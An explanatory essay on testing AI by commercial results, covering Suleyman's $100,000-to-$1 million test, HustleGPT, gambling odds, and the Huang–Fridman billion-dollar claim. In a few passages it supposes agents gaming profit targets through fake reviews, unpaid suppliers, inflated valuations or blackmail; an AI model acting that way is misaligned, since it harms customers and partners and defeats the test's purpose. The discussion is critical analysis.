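# Testing AI by whether it can build a business: economic-milestone tests and how they fail

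## What an economic-milestone test is and why people propose one

An economic-milestone test judges an artificial intelligence (AI) by a commercial result. For example, an AI might receive $100,000 and pass if it turns the money into $1 million within a few months. Some proposers treat a pass as evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term without an agreed definition that roughly means AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work. Others treat it as evidence of a less advanced level. Either way, people tend to read a pass as a sign of general capability, the ability to do well across many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. The AIs tested are usually agents, meaning AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser, code or a bank account.

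### From conversation to jobs to businesses

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two unseen players, a person and a machine, and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator can ask about anything (Turing's sample questions cover a sonnet, a sum and a chess position), so the game can test a wide range of knowledge. However, it tests only what the players can say. They may boast of any skill, "but the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations."

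Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments with nearly 500 participants in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed for the human 73% of the time when researchers told it to play a particular character. Interrogators were therefore right only 27% of the time, well below Turing's 70%. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed for the human 23% of the time, so interrogators were right 77% of the time against it, just seven points above Turing's figure. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers, concluded that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems. GPT-4.5's success "barely made the news", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We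 Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed testing AI by its work instead of its conversation. His employment test, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, requires AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and measures progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), give examples from a list of more than 1,500 jobs: roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, marriage and family counselor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these, and answered that humans do all of them. His goal, in a passage that *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) reproduces, was a general-purpose system that can learn any of the jobs, rather than thousands of specialised machines.

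Nilsson's employment test first required machines to perform the jobs, and later only to be capable of automating them, partly because many jobs will disappear anyway. *What is AGI?* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013) points out this change. An economic-milestone test restores the requirement of actual performance, because the AI has to earn the money. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises a different objection, that the employment test considers paid, visible work and ignores the unpaid and unnoticed work that every job also contains. Requiring an AI to run a business partly answers this objection, because a shop will soon be in trouble if its manager does only the listed tasks.

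Researchers still propose and run tests of whether AI can hold a job. In the interview *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes an "economic Turing test". An employer takes on an agent for one or three months, and the agent passes for that role if the employer decides to hire it and it turns out to be a machine. Mann would call AI "transformative" once agents pass for about half of all jobs, weighted by money. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) suggests that a judge design several days of computer-based work, such as training as a call centre operator and then taking calls, and keep the plan secret beforehand. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the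 index came out, and that the best by mid-2026, the model Fable 5, completed 15.8%.

In each of these tests, someone else has already decided what work is worth doing, but the founder of a business has to decide that themselves by finding out what strangers will pay for.

Proposed tests for AGI moved gradually from doing jobs to running businesses. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) traces the use of financial measures for AGI to that definition. In 2023, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed the $100,000 challenge in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*. The following year, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) reported that OpenAI had drawn up an internal scale of five levels, from chatbots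 to AI that can do the work of an organisation. In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested building a company worth $1 billion as a test for AGI.

### Why a commercial result appeals

Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* says a milestone can gauge progress toward real-world impact and focus collective effort on hard problems. A commercial target looks well suited to both uses, and it appeals partly because it requires many skills at once. Even a small online shop needs someone to choose a product, find a supplier, negotiate, write the listing, answer complaints and keep the books, and a bad enough failure at any of these can put it out of business.

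Most AI benchmarks, the standard task sets developers use to compare models, cover much smaller pieces of work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. It also found that 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes it more likely that a model saw the questions during training and can recall the answers. Even without such leaks, Ng points out, developers tune their models, at least indirectly, to any test set that is public in advance. A market has no fixed set of answers to recall. Any large model has probably absorbed the many online guides to starting a shop, but competitors can read them too, and they don't contain next month's prices.

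Running a business also tests how an agent deals with people whose interests conflict with its own. If a product sells, rivals copy it and undercut the price, whereas exam questions stay the same however well the agent answers them. Suppliers hold out for better terms, and some customers lie to get refunds. An agent that does well only with cooperative people will lose money, and a written exam would probably not reveal that weakness.

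A sum of money is also easier for most people to understand than a score of 57% on a test of cognitive abilities. Ng complains that businesses announce AGI within a few quarters by setting a much lower bar than the public has in mind. A bar set in dollars is harder to lower in this way, provided that someone has specified beforehand exactly which sum counts.

### The four parts of a test

Suppose an investor wants to test an AI agent by having it run an online candle shop. "Makes a lot of money" is too vague to be a test, so the investor has to specify four things.

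- Who acts. The rules must name the AI system and say what people may do for it. Somebody will probably have to open the bank account and sign contracts. May that person also stop a foolish order?
- What they start with. Cash is the obvious item. But a shop with $10,000 and 50,000 followers on social media starts far ahead of a shop with $10,000 and no followers.
- What result counts. A target of $100,000 could refer to sales, to earnings after costs, or to the price that an investor would put on the whole shop.
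- Over what time, and by whose judgement. The weeks before Christmas flatter a candle shop. Someone also has to check the accounts, preferably someone other than the company that built the agent.

Turing's 1950 forecast covered all of this in one sentence. It specified a digital computer with a stated amount of storage, typed questions, and an average interrogator who would make the correct identification no more than 70% of the time after five minutes.

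### Whose business it is

Discussions of AI and money often confuse three situations. An AI may run a business itself, such as a candle shop where it chooses the stock, sets the prices and deals with suppliers. A person may run the shop with AI, making the important decisions and leaving the emails and product photographs to a model. Or a company may sell AI, such as a software firm that charges candle shops a monthly fee for an agent.

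Profit is direct evidence of what AI can do by itself only when the AI runs the business. When a person runs it with AI, the person is responsible for some of the success, and the accounts don't show how much. If a company sells AI, its income is real evidence that customers find the product useful, but the company's staff also help earn that income. In the *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* interview, Mann said that Anthropic's model Claude writes about 95% of the code, but he also described the company as hiring "super aggressively".

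Tests based on national growth measure what a whole economy does with AI rather than what any one venture earns.

### Revenue, profit, valuation and autonomy

Revenue is what customers pay, and profit is what remains after all costs. If the agent sells 2,000 candles at $20 each, the shop has revenue of $40,000. If wax, postage, advertising and the bill for running the AI model come to $45,000, it has lost $5,000. Large companies can show the same pattern. According to Kahn, OpenAI reportedly told investors that it took in $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and burned through $8 billion in cash.

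A valuation is an estimate of what a whole company is worth, often inferred from the price of a small share. An investor who pays $50,000 for 5% of the candle shop values it at $1 million, although nobody has offered that much for the whole shop. The loss-making shop would pass a test that requires a million-dollar company but fail one that requires any profit.

Autonomy is the share of a venture's decisions and actions that the AI takes without human choice or help. It is hard to measure because some decisions matter much more than others. If a shop's AI agent answers 500 emails and writes every product description while the owner chooses the supplier and sets the prices, the agent has done nearly everything by a simple count, but the owner has made the two choices that probably determine whether the shop makes money.

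### How a test can mislead

A false positive occurs when an AI passes but lacks the general capability the test was meant to detect. For example, it might pass because a celebrity posts a photograph of one of the candles and the stock sells out. An AI could also pass through one narrow skill. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023), a post on a linguistics blog, notes that people do not usually treat automated trading as a measure of the trading system's own intelligence. AI research has met this problem before, with chess. MIRI quotes leading researchers who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to reach "the core of human intellectual endeavor", but the machines that later beat the best human players could do little besides play chess.

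Luck becomes a bigger problem when many people try. If 1,000 agents each launch a product and 1% of products take off by chance, about ten agents will pass and get the attention, while the failures go unnoticed. This is called a selection effect. One reader of the Language Log post asked how many failed products the AI gets before and after its one hit. Repeating the test would help, as would comparing the agent with a rule-based baseline, a simple fixed program that does the same task without a language model. If a program that reorders stock every Monday and charges double the cost price earns as much as the agent, the agent's profit is weak evidence of its abilities.

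A false negative occurs when a system has the capability but fails the test. For example, a bank might close an agent's account because its rules do not allow a machine to hold one, and the business would then fail even if the agent ran it well. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which sorts AI systems into levels of performance and generality, argues that a definition of AGI should rest on what a system could do, not on whether it is deployed, because legal, ethical and social obstacles may prevent deployment. This argument is hard to reconcile with an economic-milestone test. Removing the real bank and customers would make false negatives rarer, but it would also reduce the contact with real opposition that made the test attractive. The test would produce false negatives for people too, since many intelligent and capable people, as the Language Log post observes,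 would decline to play such a game or would be bad at it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. For the candle shop, the task is running the shop, the metric is profit, and the phenomenon is general capability. Both the task and the metric represent general capability only loosely, because running one shop draws on a small part of what people can do, and profit depends on the price of wax as well as on the manager. Morris and colleagues also doubt whether economic value captures the full spectrum of intelligence, though they allow that artistic creativity may show up in sales of books and films, and emotional intelligence in the success of a chief executive.

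How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. Another reader of the Language Log post defended the $100,000 challenge as a test of whether a system will make a big difference in the world by itself, since anyone who can "reliably" multiply money tenfold will soon have a great deal of wealth and power. The commercial result is much closer to what that test is meant to measure. But the defence assumes the system can repeat its success, and one success cannot establish that.

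Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. An agent told to maximise revenue can sell candles that cost $12 for $8, which raises sales while the shop goes broke. The Turing test had a similar problem. Ng recounts that in the Loebner Prize, a contest that put Turing's game into practice, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges, perhaps more than intelligence did. A profit target removes the incentive to sell at a loss, but an agent can still raise profit, at least for a few months, by posting fake reviews or not paying suppliers. Morris and colleagues also see a safety problem, because an AI that pursues only financial profit may do things its makers never wanted.

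## Turning $100,000 into $1 million: Mustafa Suleyman's test

Suleyman described his test in 2023, when he ran Inflection AI, first in MIT Technology Review in July and then in his book *The Coming Wave* in September. He called it the Modern Turing Test. To pass, an AI has to "make $1 million on a retail web platform" within a few months, starting with a $100,000 investment.

### The instruction and the steps

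Suleyman noted that GPT-4 could already outline a business strategy and draft advertising copy. To pass his test, an AI would then have to research and design a product, deal with manufacturers and logistics firms, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. Fortune (2023), which covered the book's version in June, described a shorter sequence in which the AI devises an original product, writes an e-commerce plan, finds a manufacturer and lists the item for sale. In Bloomberg's account, which Language Log quotes, the AI finds the manufacturer on Alibaba and sells the product on Amazon.

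Suleyman lets a person open the bank account, sign the contracts and "approve various points". The first two are mostly formalities, but approval can be a large contribution. Someone who rejects four bad product ideas and accepts the fifth has more or less chosen the product. *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, has a stricter rule. The AI may hire a designer, but it must decide for itself whether the design is good enough to sell. The AI's owners may do only what the law reserves for humans.

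"Make" is also vague, since it could mean $1 million in sales, in the bank, or in profit. Manifold chose net income of at least $1 million and allowed 12 months. That is a good deal harder than reaching $1 million in sales. If the AI sells a lamp for $50 that costs $40 to make, ship and advertise, it reaches $1 million in sales after 20,000 lamps, but its profit is only $200,000. It has to sell 100,000 lamps to make a profit of $1 million.

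The starting sum limits the speed too. At $40 each, $100,000 pays for 2,500 lamps. If the AI spends everything it earns on the next batch, its money grows by a quarter each time, and it needs eleven batches to reach $1 million. At one batch a month, that takes longer than "a few months". If the lamp costs only $25, the money doubles with each batch and four batches are enough. The deadline therefore pushes the AI to find a product with a very high margin, or a supplier who will wait to be paid.

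### What the test is meant to detect

Suleyman wrote that he wanted to know whether a machine could make a meaningful impact in the world, rather than "whether the machine is intelligent as such". He called a system that can do this artificial capable intelligence, or ACI, and placed it between existing AI and AGI. An ACI could pursue complicated goals with minimal oversight. Inside a company, it could sell, manufacture, hire and plan while a small team of human managers checked its work.

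Suleyman concluded that systems that passed would be able to help win elections, run infrastructure, hack rivals and "take enemy territory". He argued that most business now happens through screens, so an AI that can run one business through a screen can do many other things the same way. This is plausible for similar kinds of office work but much less so for elections and wars. The opponents there are different, and a mistake may be impossible to reverse, whereas an Amazon seller who orders the wrong lamp can discount it and try another.

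Suleyman also thought such a system too dangerous to release without preparation. He called for a conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone released one. This makes his test awkward to run, because an agent can only take it by dealing with real suppliers and customers.

### The 2026 version and the forecasts

In January 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, restated the test in a post on X, which telecomlive reproduces: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" He called ACI the next big milestone he was watching for on the way to AGI, as Agarwal (2026) also reported in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*.

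The new word, "legally", rules out theft and fraud. This is a reasonable precaution, since in mid-2025 users of the forecasting site Metaculus saw an 80% chance that someone would report an AI successfully blackmailing a person for more than $1,000 by the end of 2028. But the post leaves out the earlier conditions that the agent use a retail platform and finish within a few months. Read literally, it would let an agent pass by winning at a licensed casino or holding shares for several decades. Suleyman may well have intended the old conditions to stand, since he still called it the modern Turing test and posts on X are usually short.

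Suleyman's forecasts have varied. In July 2023 he thought something like a pass "could be as little as two years away" (mid-2025 at the earliest). He said developers still had to improve hierarchical planning, which means breaking a large goal into smaller ones and combining the results, and give systems reliable memory and up-to-date data on things like components. The news story *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions* reports that at the World Economic Forum in January 2024, he predicted AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years. Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, a newsletter by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, reports that Suleyman expected these abilities to begin to appear by 2027. None of these dates is a firm deadline, and his January 2026 post implies he did not think any system had passed yet.

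### HustleGPT

The best-known early attempt at a similar test came before Suleyman's article and used much less money. On March 15, 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, a brand designer and writer named Jackson Greathouse Fall told the model that it was "HustleGPT, an entrepreneurial AI" with $100 and one goal, to make as much money as possible. Windows Central's *ChatGPT tried to run a business... it failed* (2023) recounts that Fall would act as its "human counterpart" and promised to buy anything it told him to. He ruled out illegal schemes and manual labour, and said he would post daily updates for 30 days.

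The Hustle's *What happened with HustleGPT* reports that GPT-4 suggested an affiliate marketing site for sustainable products, which would recommend other companies' goods and earn a commission when visitors followed its links and bought them. At Fall's request, GPT-4 also supplied prompts for an image generator. Asia Business Daily's *What Happened When I Told GPT-4, "Here's $100, Go Make Money"* mentions Facebook advertising among GPT-4's proposals.

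The audience grew far faster than the business. Fortune (2023) reported that Fall had fewer than 4,000 Twitter followers before the experiment and more than 96,000 by March 19. Around then, according to Asia Business Daily, the venture had earned $130, and Fall was receiving many private messages offering investment.

Publicity probably accounts for most of the $130 and nearly all of the investment offers. A site a few days old gets few visitors from search engines, while tens of thousands of people were reading Fall's posts about this one. If one follower in a thousand had bought something, the site would have had 96 customers without any skill on GPT-4's part. Fall did not run a second site in secret for comparison, so nobody can work out exactly how much was due to publicity. The investors who wrote to him were presumably more interested in a famous experiment than in a new affiliate site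 that had taken in $130.

The publicity was also hard to repeat. Other people soon started their own HustleGPT accounts, but only Fall could get attention for starting the craze. His own success did not last either. The Hustle describes viral fame followed by a backlash, and Windows Central's headline calls the business a failure. Information Age's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* compares the experiment with Suleyman's test and finds that it falls short. Apart from the sum, GPT-4 could not act for itself. It gave advice, and Fall built the site, spent the money and decided what to ask next.

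### How often luck alone would pass

An agent with no business skill at all could try to pass by gambling. Suppose it plays a fair game, meaning one in which the average gain from every bet is zero, and stops when it has either $1 million or nothing. Let p be its chance of reaching $1 million. Since the bets neither gain nor lose money on average, the average final sum must equal the starting sum:

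p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $100,000

So p is 1/10. The agent can make large bets or small ones, in any order, and the answer stays the same.

If ten such agents play independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). Together they stake $1 million and on average end up with $1 million, so a company could try to produce a winner this way at no expected cost and then not disclose the losers.

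Real casinos are not fair, but this lowers the chance of passing less than one might expect. On an American roulette wheel, a bet on red wins 18 times in 38. An agent that always stakes as much as it can without overshooting $1 million succeeds about 8% of the time. If a company runs ten such agents, the chance that at least one passes is about 57%. The company loses roughly $180,000 on average, a small expense for being able to claim that it passed a famous test.

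Raising the target makes a lucky pass rarer. An agent that starts with $100,000 and aims for $1 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in a fair game. Ten agents would produce a winner about 0.1% of the time, and a company would need around 6,900 agents for an even chance of at least one winner. But if a million people each tried with their own agent, about 100 would succeed by luck.

A time limit does little to stop an agent from gambling. Four wins in a row can take it from $100,000 to $200,000, $400,000, $800,000 and, with a smaller last bet, $1 million within minutes. The limit mainly rules out slow investing, and may even encourage gambling, because growing the money tenfold in six months requires a return of about 47% a month.

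A ban on speculation works better. Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading* is a smaller version of the test, in which an AI starts with no more than $100. Its rules exclude trading, gambling and anything else where someone could easily launch many agents and have some of them earn a lot by chance. When a reader asked whether it would count if 100 AIs placed sports bets and one of them won $10,000, the question's author said no. In a fair game, each agent would have a 1 in 100 chance of turning $100 into $10,000, so at least one of the hundred would succeed about 63% of the time.

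Suleyman's 2023 requirement of a product also rules out the casino and makes success by luck less likely. An unskilled seller pays for stock, advertising and fees before making any sales, so it probably loses money on average. An agent that does no better than break even on average, and has no other money to draw on, has at most a 1/10 chance of multiplying its funds tenfold. The unskilled seller's chance is lower, perhaps much lower, but it isn't zero, because worthless products sometimes become popular.

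A product requirement can make a pass much stronger evidence that an agent is capable. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the agents entered are capable and that capable agents pass half the time. If unskilled agents pass 10% of the time, only about 21% of the agents that pass are capable. If a product requirement cuts the unskilled pass rate to 1%, that share rises to about 72%.

### Claims that an AI has already done it

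Diamandis wrote in Metatrends that Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X, had already passed the test. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and after it promoted a cryptocurrency token, the value of its holdings rose above $1 million. Truth Terminal did not pass the 2023 test, because it designed no product, dealt with no manufacturer and sold nothing on a retail platform. Its fortune was also the value of tokens it held rather than money from customers.

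A stronger case comes from betting, although nobody presented it as a pass. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that the founder of the start-up Preseen said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. The chance of doing that in a fair game is about 1 in 57,000. Luck could still explain it if tens of thousands of people had tried, but there is other evidence of skill. Preseen's AI beat every human in a finance forecasting tournament and came third in a general one, the spring Metaculus Cup, although it had dropped to about 40th partway through the summer contest.

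This comes close to meeting the wording of Suleyman's 2026 post. The starting sum was far below $100,000, which made the task harder in one way but easier in another, because a small bettor can profit from mispriced bets that are too small for $100,000. The case doesn't meet the 2023 wording, because the AI had no product and no shop.

Whether the AI's profit on Kalshi is evidence of general capability depends on what forecasting requires. Astral Codex Ten considers forecasting "a messy human-level skill" that draws on all our higher faculties, so it is less narrow than chess. Yet the AI did not have to negotiate with a supplier or calm down an angry customer. The founder also said the AI could not repeat the feat, because it had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

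No publicly documented venture seems to have passed the test as worded in 2023, although companies have since given AI agents similar sums to run real shops.

### Objections and replies

Hackaday's *The Turing Test is Dead* (2023) observed that by this measure "most of us aren't intelligent, either", and called the idea particularly capitalistic. Few people could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months by selling things online. The reply is that Suleyman was not trying to measure intelligence, and that a test can be useful even if most capable people fail it, as long as those who pass really are capable. Running a marathon in under two and a half hours proves that someone is fit, though many fit runners are slower. But by this reasoning, a failed attempt is almost worthless as evidence. The reasoning also depends on lucky passes being rare, which a single trial cannot ensure.

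Hackaday also suggested that a simple spreadsheet script could turn $100,000 into $1 million by picking mutual funds, given enough time. At a steady return of 7% a year, this would take about 34 years. The 2023 wording of the test rules out this approach because it sets a limit of a few months and requires retail sales, but the 2026 wording does not.

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues make the more basic criticism that the test is narrower than OpenAI's definition of AGI. They rate AI systems separately on performance, which runs from slightly better than an unskilled person to better than every human, and on generality, the range of tasks on which the system performs at that level. A chess program scores as high as possible on performance but very low on generality. On this scheme, an agent that passed Suleyman's test would have shown high performance at one complicated activity,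 online retail, but we would have learned little about its generality.

They do see a strength in the test, because starting a retail business is a long task with many steps, of a kind that people value. Retail also draws on many skills, so a defender of the test could argue that it is less narrow than it looks. But an agent can be poor at several of these skills and still pass if its product is good enough, so a profit figure alone does not show which skills it has.

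Requiring the AI to make its money legally only partly addresses Morris and colleagues' worry about an AI that pursues only profit. An agent can stay within the law while selling shoddy goods, making its subscriptions tedious to cancel or promoting a worthless token to its followers. An examiner could forbid such things, but would then have to judge the agent's conduct as well as how much money it makes, and the test would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

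Morris and colleagues' case for measuring potential rather than deployment also applies to Suleyman's test. He wanted to know what an AI "can do", which is a matter of potential, but he would find out by having it earn real money, which also depends on Amazon's rules for sellers and a bank's cooperation. That dependence is a serious fault in a measure of how capable AI has become, though it may be acceptable in a warning that AI is about to change the economy, since an AI that no platform will admit can't change retail very much.

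### What forecasters expected

In April 2024 the Metaculus user Spirit59 turned the test into a forecasting question. Metaculus' *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, "Go make $1 million"* (2024) repeats Suleyman's instruction in full, including the retail platform, the few months and the $100,000, and sets a deadline of January 1, 2030. "Make" and "a few months" are as vague in the question as in the original instruction.

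The combined forecast has stayed low. It was 13% in about autumn 2024, rose to 16.3%, and reached 17.8% in mid-2025 before falling to 12% by September. The latest available figure, from November 2025, is 13%, based on 64 forecasters. It predates the AI models released in 2026, so it may well understate what forecasters would say now.

The forecasters also disagreed widely. In mid-2025 the range displayed beside the 17.8% ran from 8% to 61%. Some of that spread may come from different readings of the question, because the answer depends on more than whether an AI could do the job. Somebody also has to put up $100,000, let the agent run the business with little interference and publish the accounts, which a person whose agent could reliably multiply money tenfold might not want to do.

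Manifold's stricter version stood at 15% in April 2025, close to Metaculus's figure, although its deadline of August 2026 was more than three years earlier. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, and Manifold's came from only about a dozen traders.

Metaculus users were much more confident that an AI would pass a test of conversation. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) concerns a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a demanding version of Turing's game. Forecasters gave an AI an 85% chance of passing this version by the end of the decade in September 2025, when the forecast for Suleyman's test was 12%.

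## An AI that starts and runs a billion-dollar company

In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman described to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, an AI that could start and run a billion-dollar company, and Huang answered that AI could already do this. Fridman's target is a thousand times higher than Suleyman's, but it is based on what the company is worth rather than how much money the AI makes. Investors sometimes value a company highly before it has sold anything.

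### The exchange

In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman agreed with Huang that any forecast of AGI depends on how one defines it. He then offered a definition he admitted was perhaps "ridiculous": an AI that could "essentially do your job", meaning "start, grow, and run" a successful technology company. Huang asked whether the company had to be a good one, and Fridman said it had to be worth more than a billion dollars.

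He said the AI's work would include innovating, finding customers, selling to them, managing, and building a team of "some agents, some humans". He had in mind a program that the transcript spells "Open-Claude", almost certainly OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents on models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. He asked whether such an AI was five, ten, 15 or 20 years away.

"I think it's now," Huang said. "I think we've achieved AGI." When Fridman asked whether an AI could run a billion-dollar company, Huang called it possible, because "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." An agent might create an app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, and the business might close shortly afterwards. Huang said many companies of the internet era had been like this, and most of their websites were no more sophisticated than what an agent could now produce. He also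 imagined a digital influencer or a virtual-pet app that became an instant success and faded after a couple of months. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

The qualification did not escape reporters. Keegan, in *Jensen Huang: We have achieved AGI now... sort of*, put it in the headline.

### The answer, word by word

Fridman asked for an AI that is "able to" build such a company, so Huang could be right even if no AI had yet done it. But Huang made the much weaker claim that a success was "not out of the question". It is also not out of the question that someone who buys a lottery ticket will win $1 billion, but that chance doesn't make them able to win lotteries.

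Huang's example fits "start" fairly well because the agent creates a web service and puts it online. But Fridman also wanted the AI to find its customers, and in Huang's example they appear "all of a sudden".

This case involves almost no "growing" or "running" of a company. The app gains users, but the company does not hire anyone, add a second product or enter a new market. It also closes after two months, before most of the difficulties of running a company can arise, such as replacing an ageing product or keeping a valued engineer from leaving.

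Huang's own job, which Fridman made the standard, looks very different. Earlier in the interview, Huang recalled the decision to put CUDA, Nvidia's system for general-purpose computing on graphics chips, into the GeForce chips it sold to gamers. This raised the cost of the chips by about half, but gamers would not pay extra. Nvidia's gross profit vanished, and its market value fell from roughly $7 billion to $1.5 billion. Anyone judging Huang by that market value soon after the decision would have concluded that he was doing his job badly. Huang said it took a decade before the company could comfortably afford the decision. CUDA later became a foundation of modern AI, and by March 2026 Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion. Huang thinks agents have no chance of building Nvidia, so his answer to the first part of Fridman's definition, an AI that can do "your job", is apparently no.

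The remaining requirement is that the company be "worth more than a billion". Two billion payments of 50 cents would bring in $1 billion in revenue. Suppose that half of it goes on payment fees, servers, advertising, running the AI and taxes. The company then has $500 million in the bank, and if everyone knows that it is about to close, it is worth about that much. It could be worth more than $1 billion in only two ways. It could have over $1 billion left after costs, but at 50 cents per customer and with half the revenue still going on costs, that would take more than four billion paying customers, about half the people in the world. Or investors could mistakenly expect the payments to continue and value the company at more than $1 billion, in which case Huang's app would meet the target because of their mistake.

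Fridman's definition also has gaps. It doesn't specify the starting capital, so an agent given $2 billion in cash could have a company worth more than $1 billion without doing anything. It also allows human employees without saying which decisions they can make. Allowing employees is reasonable up to a point, because human founders depend on their staff too, and choosing good people is part of the job. But if the agent hires an experienced manager and approves whatever the manager suggests, the company's success is evidence of the manager's ability rather than the agent's.

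### How a company comes to be worth a billion dollars

The market value of a company on the stock exchange is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and thousands of buyers and sellers set that price every day. Most start-ups are private, so their valuations come from the last time they sold shares to investors. As with the candle shop, an investor who pays $10 million for 1% of a start-up values the whole company at $1 billion, although only $10 million has changed hands and the price may reflect one investor's opinion.

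Start-ups usually sell more than 1% of the company. In a typical case, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Serval raises $75M at $1B valuation to automate help desk request processing* (2025), investors paid $75 million for a stake that works out to 7.5%.

This arithmetic assumes that every share is worth as much as the ones just sold, which is rarely true, because new investors usually receive special protection. Suppose the investor who paid $10 million for 1% has the right to get that money back before other shareholders receive anything. If the company later sells for only $20 million, the investor collects $10 million, half of the total, and the owners of the other 99% share the rest. The investor paid for this protection as well as for the shares, but the usual calculation prices all the other shares as if they had the same protection.

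*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) calculates how far a startup's reported valuation can exceed its fair value. Its main example is the payments company Square, which sold 9.7 million new shares at $15.46 each in October 2014, raising $150 million. Newspapers reported a valuation of $6 billion, which is $15.46 times Square's 388 million shares, including stock options. But Square had promised the new investors at least $15.46 a share if another company bought it, and at least $18.56 a share if it went public. Gornall and Strebulaev put Square's fair value at $2.2 billion. When Square went public a year later, it sold shares at $9 and had to give the protected investors extra shares to make up the difference.

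Gornall and Strebulaev then applied the same method to 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. In the final version of the paper, they found that the reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and that 14 were more than double it. With the average overstatement, a company valued at $1 billion would be worth about $676 million. After the correction, 65 of the 135 companies fell below $1 billion.

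A company's reported valuation can rise while the company loses value. In 2008, after several failed launches, the rocket company SpaceX promised buyers of new shares twice their money back, which let it sell them at a price that raised its valuation by 36%. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company's fair value had fallen by 67%. They do not accuse SpaceX of manipulation, since money was hard to raise during the financial crisis. But an agent whose only goal was a $1 billion valuation could use the same method deliberately, by offering one investor guarantees so generous that the investor would hardly care about the price per share.

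Their estimates may still overvalue start-ups in a boom. The method assumes that the newest investors paid the correct price for their protected shares, and uses that price to work out the value of the other shares. It therefore corrects for the guarantees but not for excessive enthusiasm. However, their sample predates the current AI companies, whose contracts may be different.

Some AI start-ups have also recently reached high valuations by selling the same equity at two prices. Temkin, in *Why AI Startups Are Selling the Same Equity at Two Different Prices*, describes how the venture capital firm Redpoint invested in Aaru, which uses AI to simulate customers for market research. Redpoint invested a large part of its money at a valuation of $450 million and a smaller part at $1 billion. Other investors paid the higher price, and Aaru could call itself a unicorn. Suppose an investor puts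 $30 million into a company at a valuation of $450 million and $10 million at $1 billion. It gets about 7.7% of the company for $40 million, which implies a valuation of about $520 million, a little over half the $1 billion headline figure.

In Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step*, Louis Lehot, a lawyer who works on such deals, compares the practice to "selling the same house twice in the same afternoon". He cites a count of 20 such deals within six to twelve months, so most start-ups evidently do not do this. He thinks the higher price can be justified if something important happens between the two sales, such as a large new contract.

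### How quickly AI start-ups get there

Even a correctly calculated valuation is mostly a forecast of what a company will earn, and in 2026 investors made very optimistic forecasts about very young companies. According to figures from the investment firm Accel, one in five of the 86 European and Israeli companies that became unicorns from 2023 onwards did so within two years of founding, compared with one in twenty before the generative AI boom (Nolan, 2026, *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status*). Blacksmith, a start-up that tests computer code, nearly doubled its valuation in two months, reaching $1 billion in October (Nolan, 2026, *AI code-testing startup Blacksmith hits $1 billion valuation as AI-written code surges*).

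Valuations have risen just as fast among more valuable companies. Shen (2026), in *VCs are minting decacorns at a record pace*, counts 42 companies that first reached $10 billion in roughly the first nine months of 2026, compared with 34 in all of 2021, the previous record year. Former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean founded Discovery Loop in August. The company was reportedly seeking a $10 billion valuation from the start and raised its target to $50 billion a month later. Shen observes that AI is producing rapid growth in revenue and also in valuations, the latter "sometimes without the former".

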